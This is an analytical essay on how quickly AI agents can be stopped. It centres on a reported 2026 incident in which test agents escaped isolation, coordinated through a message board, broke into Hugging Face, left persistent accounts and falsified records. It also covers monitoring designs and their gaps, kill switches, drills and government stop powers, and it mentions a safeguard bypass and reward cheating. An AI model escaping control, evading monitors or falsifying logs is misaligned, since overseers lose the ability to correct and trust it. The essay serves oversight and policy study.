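Suppose an agent takes two actions a second and 1% of them are irreversible. On average, it will complete about 22 irreversible actions in 18 minutes and 0.7 in 35 seconds. If the irreversible actions come at random, the chance of at least one in 35 seconds is about 50%. The agent would have to stop within about five seconds to bring that chance down to 10%.

The formula assumes a steady pace and counts every irreversible action as equally bad, although a single command did all the damage at PocketOS. But it shows that an operator can reduce q by narrowing permissions and r by limiting speed. Adding agents raises r. If 700 agents each act once a minute, together they take nearly 12 actions a second. At the same 1%, they would complete about four irreversible actions in 35 seconds and 126 in 18 minutes.

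An alarm can also reduce q if it automatically suspends the agent's permission to take irreversible actions while a person investigates. If the person is slow to decide, some work is lost but the agent does little damage.

### July 2026: what people knew, and when

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test in an environment meant to be isolated and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and the times are in UTC.

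| 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left one another messages on a shared internal service during training, and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the service | A security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop |
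| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the service offline and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI's timeline lists no response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories | OpenAI's timeline lists no response |
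| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alarm sounded at 12:03. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and then announced its part in the attack |

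The alarm on 27 June led staff to the right test and to the message board two weeks before the break-in, so detection worked, but the decision about how to respond failed. Stopping a test loses little because the company can run it again later. On 5 July staff understood that agents had taken over the service, and they closed the routes they knew about. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet realise that the agents had built a message board or why it mattered, although an internal team had seen it in May. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response.

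On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first attempt to stop the tests. Apart from the alarm, everything in OpenAI's detailed timeline for that afternoon happened during this interval. During it, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alarm. An intruder with those credentials may be able to interfere with detection.

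Even then, stopping the tests was not enough. In a separate run on 19 July, a different model had regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents left behind. Responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, and four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. An agent can leave behind accounts, keys and running programs that outlast it, so stopping an agent includes finding and removing them.

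Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had already contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it.

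Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently examined the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. That is around nine a minute, too many for a person to follow. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

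Some of the agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. The investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, including this one.

Much of the timeline also rests on OpenAI's own account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at a limited period. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the intrusion on 19 July or OpenAI's own investigation. They spent six days at the company and took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 of free model use. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Outsiders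 therefore have good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but only OpenAI's explanation of why nobody stopped them in June.

### Faster alarms

OpenAI did not run its monitors for misaligned behaviour on these tests until August, when it also set time limits for its response. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. This changes the default from June, when staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

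OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. It keeps the cost down by checking most activity cheaply and investigating only what looks suspicious. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language report on the system as OpenAI described it on 29 October, sets out four stages:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of many false alarms, and it also sends on a random 5% of what they do not flag.
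2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in isolation to test what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network records before it alerts a person.

To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. The engineers who improved the monitors also already knew what the agents had done. The technical report dates the agents' renewed internet access to just after midnight on 8 July, more than three days before the break-in, so the 30 minutes seem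 to start from a later escape.

A replay also tests only detection. The real alarm on 27 June gave OpenAI far more than 30 hours, and the agents kept running.

METR and Redwood Research tested an older version of OpenAI's monitoring, in use until 21 July, and found large gaps. About 10% of the traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor in Codex, its coding product, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent that kept working could put off the review indefinitely. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses. METR originally reported in its summary that all of them had been dealt with, but corrected this a week later.

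False alarms limit how widely OpenAI can use the system. Only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at night. Alerts from most other work wait for office hours, so the wait after a Friday evening alert could add more than two days to T. OpenAI has switched off notifications for its own staff's use of Codex.

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a day and ten of them are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 109 alarms, about 100 of them false. Staff may then grow careless about alarms, as they do about approval requests. Pausing every flagged job automatically would still be worthwhile if a correct pause prevented, on average, more than about 11 times the harm caused by a needless one. A training job can usually resume from a saved copy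 after a pause, and a break-in at another company does far more damage than the loss of an hour's computing. OpenAI has not published its monitors' detection rates, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

The monitors used in training don't pause actions while examining them, so any response comes after a delay, even when the monitors work perfectly. Codex has an optional mode that avoids this delay by having a second model review any action that needs elevated permissions before the agent can carry it out. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the July runs it examined. Like human approval, this review makes most sense for the few actions that nobody can undo.

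### From an alarm to a stop

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot despite restrictions on internet access. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a person acknowledged it three minutes after that. But the training run continued until about two and a half hours after the alert, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*.

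According to OpenAI's later account, the monitor flagged the model within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Those 18 minutes leave out most of the time until the run stopped. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically. When it did not, they were unsure whether it should have, according to OpenAI's explanation in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Both people and software could have stopped the run, but each delay may have happened because someone thought the other was responsible for stopping it.

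Nine days later, OpenAI published proposals for safer training. According to The Indian Express, the proposals included alerts to a person on call, automatic pauses of affected runs and records that agents cannot alter. On 9 November the company announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs.

Control Room gives every job an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether that number is still authorised. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, the software rejects the request. The job cannot continue without that output, so it cannot avoid the stop by ignoring an instruction. The stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because the software stores recent authorisations instead of checking with Control Room each time. OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero.

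Control Room also fails safely. If it breaks down, the software denies all requests for model output (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). An attacker or agent that disables the stop system therefore stops the research too. But an ordinary fault can also halt honest work, which gives researchers a reason to look for ways around the system. OpenAI says it continually checks for model software that bypasses Control Room.

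Using the earlier example of two actions a second, 1% of them irreversible, the delays compare as follows:

| Delay | T | Expected irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, from the alarm until staff began stopping the tests | 5 h 34 min | about 401 |
| 20 September, from the forbidden request until the run stopped | about 2 h 42 min | about 194 |
| OpenAI's alert target and pause rule used in full, then the stop command | 60 min 35 s | about 73 |
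| 20 September, until a person began reviewing the alert | up to 18 min | about 22 |
| The stop command alone | 35 s | 0.7 |

The agents did not necessarily act at this rate, so the last column is only a common basis for comparison. On that basis, eliminating the 35 seconds would barely change the result, because under OpenAI's own limits nearly all of the expected damage comes from the hour allowed for the alert and the decision. The company is working on a safeguard that would pause activity automatically if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, which would at least put a firm limit on the time allowed for the decision.

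A stop command can't stop actions an agent has already started. Control Room cuts off further model output, but the surrounding program may keep running. If the agent has just started a script that deletes files, the script could still finish. Stopping the deletions requires a second control that cuts off the program's access to the files.

CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published an independent test of Control Room or a count of how often it has stopped a job. OpenAI also hasn't shown that Control Room would have prevented the earlier incidents. Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, while the systems that serve customers have their own way to take a model offline.

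### Pausing everything

After each incident, OpenAI also stopped much more than the jobs involved. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. After the September incident it halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report on Control Room, says training resumed on 1 October.

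A broad pause is blunt but reasonable when the same fault may affect other runs and nobody yet knows which. It is also expensive, and OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays from tightening its security in August. A company that can quickly stop one job and find the fault will need fewer broad pauses.

OpenAI had already made a smaller pause before it learned of its part in the Hugging Face attack. Its paper *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes failures that staff saw while using an internal model built for long tasks, and that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It could learn from use in this case because few people had the model and it could withdraw their access. The company concluded that gradual deployment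 is valuable. On the day the paper was published, its security staff were discovering what agents running on another internal model had done without close enough monitoring.

None of these measures helps when an incident goes unnoticed. In a case involving a Medicare portal, an agent reportedly gained access on 18 June 2026, but this was discovered only in August, and the government received notice on 10 September. Detection therefore took more than six weeks, and notice came at least ten days after that, 84 days after the access. The dates don't show how much harm the agent did, but people whose records an agent has seen can't protect themselves until someone tells them. About nine days passed before OpenAI identified the source of the attack on Hugging Face, which had by then detected the intrusion itself.

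### Stand-down drills

An organisation can measure its reaction time before an incident by practising. Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything. Under this proposal, the organisation must test the agents together before giving any of them access.

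The Hugging Face attack shows why testing one agent is not enough. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and that the recipients often passed parts of their work on to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. The agent that started the message board had also designated a successor. Stopping one member of such a group would probably leave the others working, perhaps on its unfinished tasks.

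Systems like Control Room, which stop work by job number, are harder to use when agents are spread across separate jobs. The July agents came from several test runs, so responders would have needed to know which runs had cooperating agents, or to stop all of them. OpenAI's August plans included tools for stopping every job of a given type, which would help when responders don't know all the participants.

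For a company with several agents, a realistic drill could work like this:

1. Staff set the agents to work together on a copy of the live system, with a long task and the same kinds of permissions they would normally have.
2. Someone triggers an alarm without warning the people on call. An observer records when they see it, when they decide to act and when the last agent loses access.
3. Staff try each agent's keys from outside, and look for scripts still running, scheduled jobs and new accounts.
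4. They check the half-finished work and restore anything the stop has left in a damaged state.

The company can then put its measured T into the formula. It should repeat the drill at night and after any major change, since the results may depend on who is awake and on recently added permissions. Before 20 September, a drill for the people on call might have revealed the confusion over automatic stopping.

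The drill must test whether the agents lose access as well as whether they agree to stop. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because a model might recognise the exercise and behave better than usual, and its tools might still work. Even a perfect result doesn't show that anybody would notice a real problem, because the drill begins with the alarm already raised. Companies need to test their monitors separately, preferably with misbehaviour that the monitors' designers have not seen.

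### Neglect, or a harder problem?

Cybersecurity practitioners and AI safety researchers disagree about what went wrong in these incidents, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter whose writers expect AI's effects to unfold gradually. The practitioners mostly blame AI companies for ignoring basic precautions, while the researchers see a failure of alignment that they expect to get worse as agents improve.

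The timeline contains plenty of evidence for the security practitioners' view. OpenAI let many jobs share one credential. It resumed testing without the monitors it used elsewhere, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. On 19 July the agents exploited at least one publicly known flaw, and in September a model got out because of a configuration mistake. Staff did not need new science to withdraw a shared credential, repair a known flaw or stop a test after an alarm. According to the newsletter, known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

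The opposing argument is that better security fixes each escape as a separate fault, while the models keep looking for another way out. Several of the flaws the agents used were unknown at the time, so OpenAI could not have fixed them beforehand. The agents also did things together that none could have done alone, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their assignment and joined anyway.

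Training seems to have encouraged this. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes earned rewards for cheating, and that such behaviour became more common during the training runs that led to the main model. It had also trained the model to be unusually persistent, and some of the test's tasks were impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Customers also want persistence from an agent that works for hours on a difficult job, so a developer can't simply train it away.

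Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect more incidents like the HuggingFace hack, even with better security controls. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the hack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

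AI as Normal Technology doubts that the danger will arrive so suddenly, noting that these agents attracted wide attention while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. But the newsletter admits it was too confident that companies would take basic precautions. It doesn't regard the control of AI agents as solved, and it calls for more investment in safeguards outside the model, which it expects to do more good than the same money spent on alignment.

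Neglect is the better explanation for July. People at OpenAI saw the message board in May and again in June, and they had the authority to stop the test. The other side has the stronger case about the future, and its best evidence concerns detection. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading a model's written reasoning, where the July agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive. The company says newer models, including Astra, have more control over what their reasoning reveals. It avoids penalising models when a monitor catches them in training, because earlier research found that such penalties can teach models to hide their intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

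If models do learn to hide them, detection could again take weeks, and a 35-second stop command would make little difference. Operators would then depend on controls that work before anyone suspects a problem, such as withholding a permission or requiring approval before an irreversible action.

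## Who can order a stop, and how long the powers took to create

A company can have a working stop command and still not use it. Somebody must have the authority to give the order, know enough to see when it is needed and have practised giving it. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff could have stopped the cyber test but judged that they didn't need to. In September they were unsure whether the software was supposed to stop the run automatically. Both times, the company wanted its agents under control. If a company doesn't know about a danger, or would rather carry on, a government may have to order the stop, and it needs a law that already gives it the power to do so.

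Legislators can write an AI law that grants the power to order a stop, or officials can stretch an older law, and both happened in 2026. A new law takes years to write, while an older one may work the same day but gives officials little guidance on when to use it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, under an order based on a 2018 law. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, had signed an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs an export licence. The letter covered any foreign national's access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential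 to national security. The other was an export regulation covering items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a harsher account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

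Outsiders can't settle this dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the danger. Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told S&P Global that the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risks. But Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, later agreed that the company's old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong. If so, the weakness was probably too minor to justify cutting off every customer.

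Those customers lost both models for about 19 days, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool and customer-facing service that called the models and disable it or switch it to another model. It warned that systems set to adopt the newest model automatically might already be using Fable 5. When access returned on 1 July, Fable 5 had a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

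The order targeted foreign nationals but affected everyone, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick exempted the foreign employees and a group of trusted partners two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5. An emergency order should specify from the start who keeps access to investigate and repair the model. A developer can prepare for a narrower order by building a way to cut off one group of users at a time.

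The suspension worked because Anthropic still held the models. *The Kill Switch Was the Preview*, a blog essay by Granier, notes that a service can be switched off, unlike a file. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, the same letter three days later could have closed the official download page but not affected copies already downloaded. The letter also had no effect on other developers' models. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also identify the flaws described in Amazon's report.

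### Laws written for AI

The European Union took longer to create its powers. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without separate rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added those during the negotiations. They adopted the Act in May 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

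The planning rule applies to laws as well as technical controls. If a law takes 26 months from adoption to enforcement and the capability doubles every four months, legislators have to adopt the law by the time the capability reaches about 1% of the dangerous level. With a seven-month doubling time, the figure is about 8%. The delay from the Commission's proposal to enforcement was 63 months, so even with the slower doubling time, a law would have to be proposed at 0.2% of the dangerous level.

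| Measure | Date of adoption | Start of use |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | 2018 | June 2026 for a frontier model, with effect the same day |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | May 2024 | August 2026, after 26 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027, after about a year |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | 2028 for its audits, after about a year and a half |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Still a bill in November 2026 | Rules due 90 days after enactment |

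Using a power takes time as well. On 6 November, about three weeks after Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) appeared, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the number of incidents and which had occurred in Europe. It received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that formal proceedings might begin that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information. More than four months after OpenAI announced its part in the attack, the Commission was still establishing the facts.

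One difficulty is that regulators depend on companies for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

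*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research and development before a product reaches the market, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test. But the Commission could point to Article 55, which requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development.

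The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, may have a similar gap. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to other people and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of an unreleased model.

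Two of the bill's numbers also look wrong for an emergency power. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident. That is much shorter than the 84 days that passed in the Medicare case, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted three days. The bill applies only if an operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Read literally, this would exclude a model in its first days on the market, as Fable 5 was.

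Congress could also interfere with laws states have already passed. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act as introduced, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. If it took effect before federal rules were working, it could remove safeguards that New York and Illinois had spent years preparing. One of its sponsors is now reworking it to displace only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the timing of any legislation uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

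Voluntary agreements are much quicker. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six large technology companies signed a White House accord on AI. It relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An auditor can discover that a company has no working stop procedure, but a company that disagrees can carry on. The accord may improve safety at companies that already want to comply, but it gives the government no new power over those that don't.

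### Planning for a loss of control

Officials who receive a new power also need a plan for using it, because they will have little time in an emergency to work out whom to call. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues, gives planners a common scale. It classifies incidents by how many people they harm and how badly, and by how hard it is to interrupt the harm:

- A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
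- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, for example because humanity becomes extinct.

Stix and colleagues separate a deviation from more serious cases by the level of economic damage at which US agencies treat an event as national. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on the scale, using economic impact as a rough substitute for both severity and persistence, and they warn that the boundaries are inexact. The PocketOS deletion would be a deviation, and the attack on Hugging Face, which the company ended two days after detecting it, probably would be too.

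Different classes of incident need different responders. A company's own staff can usually deal with a deviation. Containing a bounded loss of control might require a government to coordinate several developers and cloud providers. Nobody can respond to a strict loss of control once it has happened, so responders have to act while the incident still looks like a deviation or a bounded loss of control.

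The definition of an emergency therefore matters. A 2025 report on preparing for such emergencies by the research organisation RAND, as quoted by Stix and colleagues, defines them as situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Some other definitions add that people have no clear way to regain control. An emergency plan based on that stricter wording would start only after the response had failed, whereas RAND's wording lets officials declare an emergency while they can still end it.

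Much of the playbook's advice concerns what to do before an incident. It advises organisations to limit the agent's access and permissions, consider whether they are putting the AI into a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure, the military or AI research itself, and examine how a failure could spread through connected systems. Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability for a single malfunction to cause a loss of control. They want governments to have broad emergency response plans that are easy to carry out.

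Legislators have adopted parts of this agenda. California's 2025 law SB 53 counts loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. The EU's Code of Practice treats loss of control as a risk that signatories must assess and reduce. These rules usefully direct companies to prepare, but they do not provide a plan for government to take charge when a company fails.

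The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new group in the US House, intends to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues report that it will use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to assess causes and advise Congress. That could help legislators learn from an incident, but a caucus has no power to stop a model.

### Stopping work in several countries

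*US Govt Orders Anthropic To Suspend Foreign Access* reports that, shortly before the Fable order, Anthropic had called for a global framework that would let governments temporarily pause the development or deployment of highly capable AI. A pause in one country may achieve little if developers elsewhere continue. *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock, 2026) discusses a broader proposal by Winter and Bullock, who want governments to build up their institutions aggressively now because nobody knows what powerful AI will be able to do. This is an argument from option value, since having the power to halt development doesn't commit a government to using it.

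An international pause would need at least four things in place beforehand:

1. **A definition of the work that has to stop.** Bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.
2. **A legal power in each country** to enforce the pause on its own developers.
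3. **A way to check that other countries have stopped.** Governments would have to know where large numbers of advanced chips are and who is renting them.
4. **A condition for starting again.** Without one, governments would find it hard to agree to the pause and harder to end it.

Some of the work on tracking chips has begun for another reason, to enforce export controls. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese developers renting restricted chips through foreign data centres. China would be unlikely to accept these measures as neutral inspections.

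The Sanders and Casar bills set a condition for ending the pause, but it depends on a federal review process that the government would still have to create. If setting that up took as long as the EU took to bring its powers into force, the pause would last more than two years. A government that built the review process first could impose a much shorter pause.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a more modest agreement to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both announcements. The main difference is that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Neither of the quoted passages defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott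 Bessent, said the two sides also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But a government can share only what it knows. OpenAI took about nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If they had attacked a Chinese company instead, Washington might have had nothing to report during that time. The channel will be useful in an emergency only if companies detect incidents quickly and tell their own governments at once.

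A joint power to halt development still looks distant. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent said the two leaders did agree that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting mentioned this.

### The danger of a ready switch

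A government with the power to switch off dangerous models can also use it for political reasons. Granier accepts that frontier models can be dangerous, but asks who controls that power and what prevents them from misusing it. He values open weights because they give people an alternative when a government or company cuts off access. He would regulate the organisations that can cause harm with AI, such as hospitals, lenders and makers of synthetic DNA, rather than the publication of weights.

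The Fable case gives this worry some support. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and said it showed the Pentagon had been right. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that the motive was political, but a secret letter without stated criteria made it hard for the government to show that it wasn't.

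In return for the government lifting the order, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). These commitments are reasonable, but no published rule limited what officials could ask for while the company's best product was offline.

Granier's alternative leaves a large gap. Rules for hospitals and lenders wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents, which did their damage before anyone had deployed them as a product, and they wouldn't deter a criminal with a copy of the weights. Screening by DNA makers is a useful extra layer, but no single company is in a position to do similar screening in cybersecurity.

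Dividing the authority is a better answer. The State, Defense and Energy Departments normally review export licence applications. But Kessler said an "is informed" letter needs no formal sign-off from any of them, so one department could impose the restriction alone. Leicht proposes dividing control to prevent this kind of concentration. Each additional signature slows the decision, so a law could let one agency order a short stop and require others to approve any extension.

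Published criteria would make it easier to see whether officials treat companies equally. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. It considers how much ability a method gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first two. A regulator would need its own version, since these companies have an interest in a lenient scale. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer knows the limits.

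A time limit matters most when officials act on weak evidence. If an emergency order expired after a week, the government would have to justify renewing it, and customers would know when to expect a decision. The developer of a hosted model can restore access after a mistaken order, as Anthropic did, so a short stop does far less harm than a permanent one. Renewals would still need a limit, or an agency could extend a temporary order indefinitely.

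Courts can check whether the government had the power it claimed, but they may be too slow to help during a short suspension. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, 11 days after the order. The government lifted the controls a week later. The legal argument against the order was serious. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether giving someone access counts as exporting a model, because the user receives answers and never sees the weights. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. If a court rejected the government's reading, the government could be left without this power during a real emergency, so Congress has a reason to settle the question beforehand.

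The government would still influence these decisions if the law were left unclear. Leicht expects companies to comply with informal requests, partly because they fear what officials might do if they refuse. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer was under no order to do so and called the limit a short-term step. A company that gives in to such a request has no order to challenge in court, and its customers may never learn what the government asked for.
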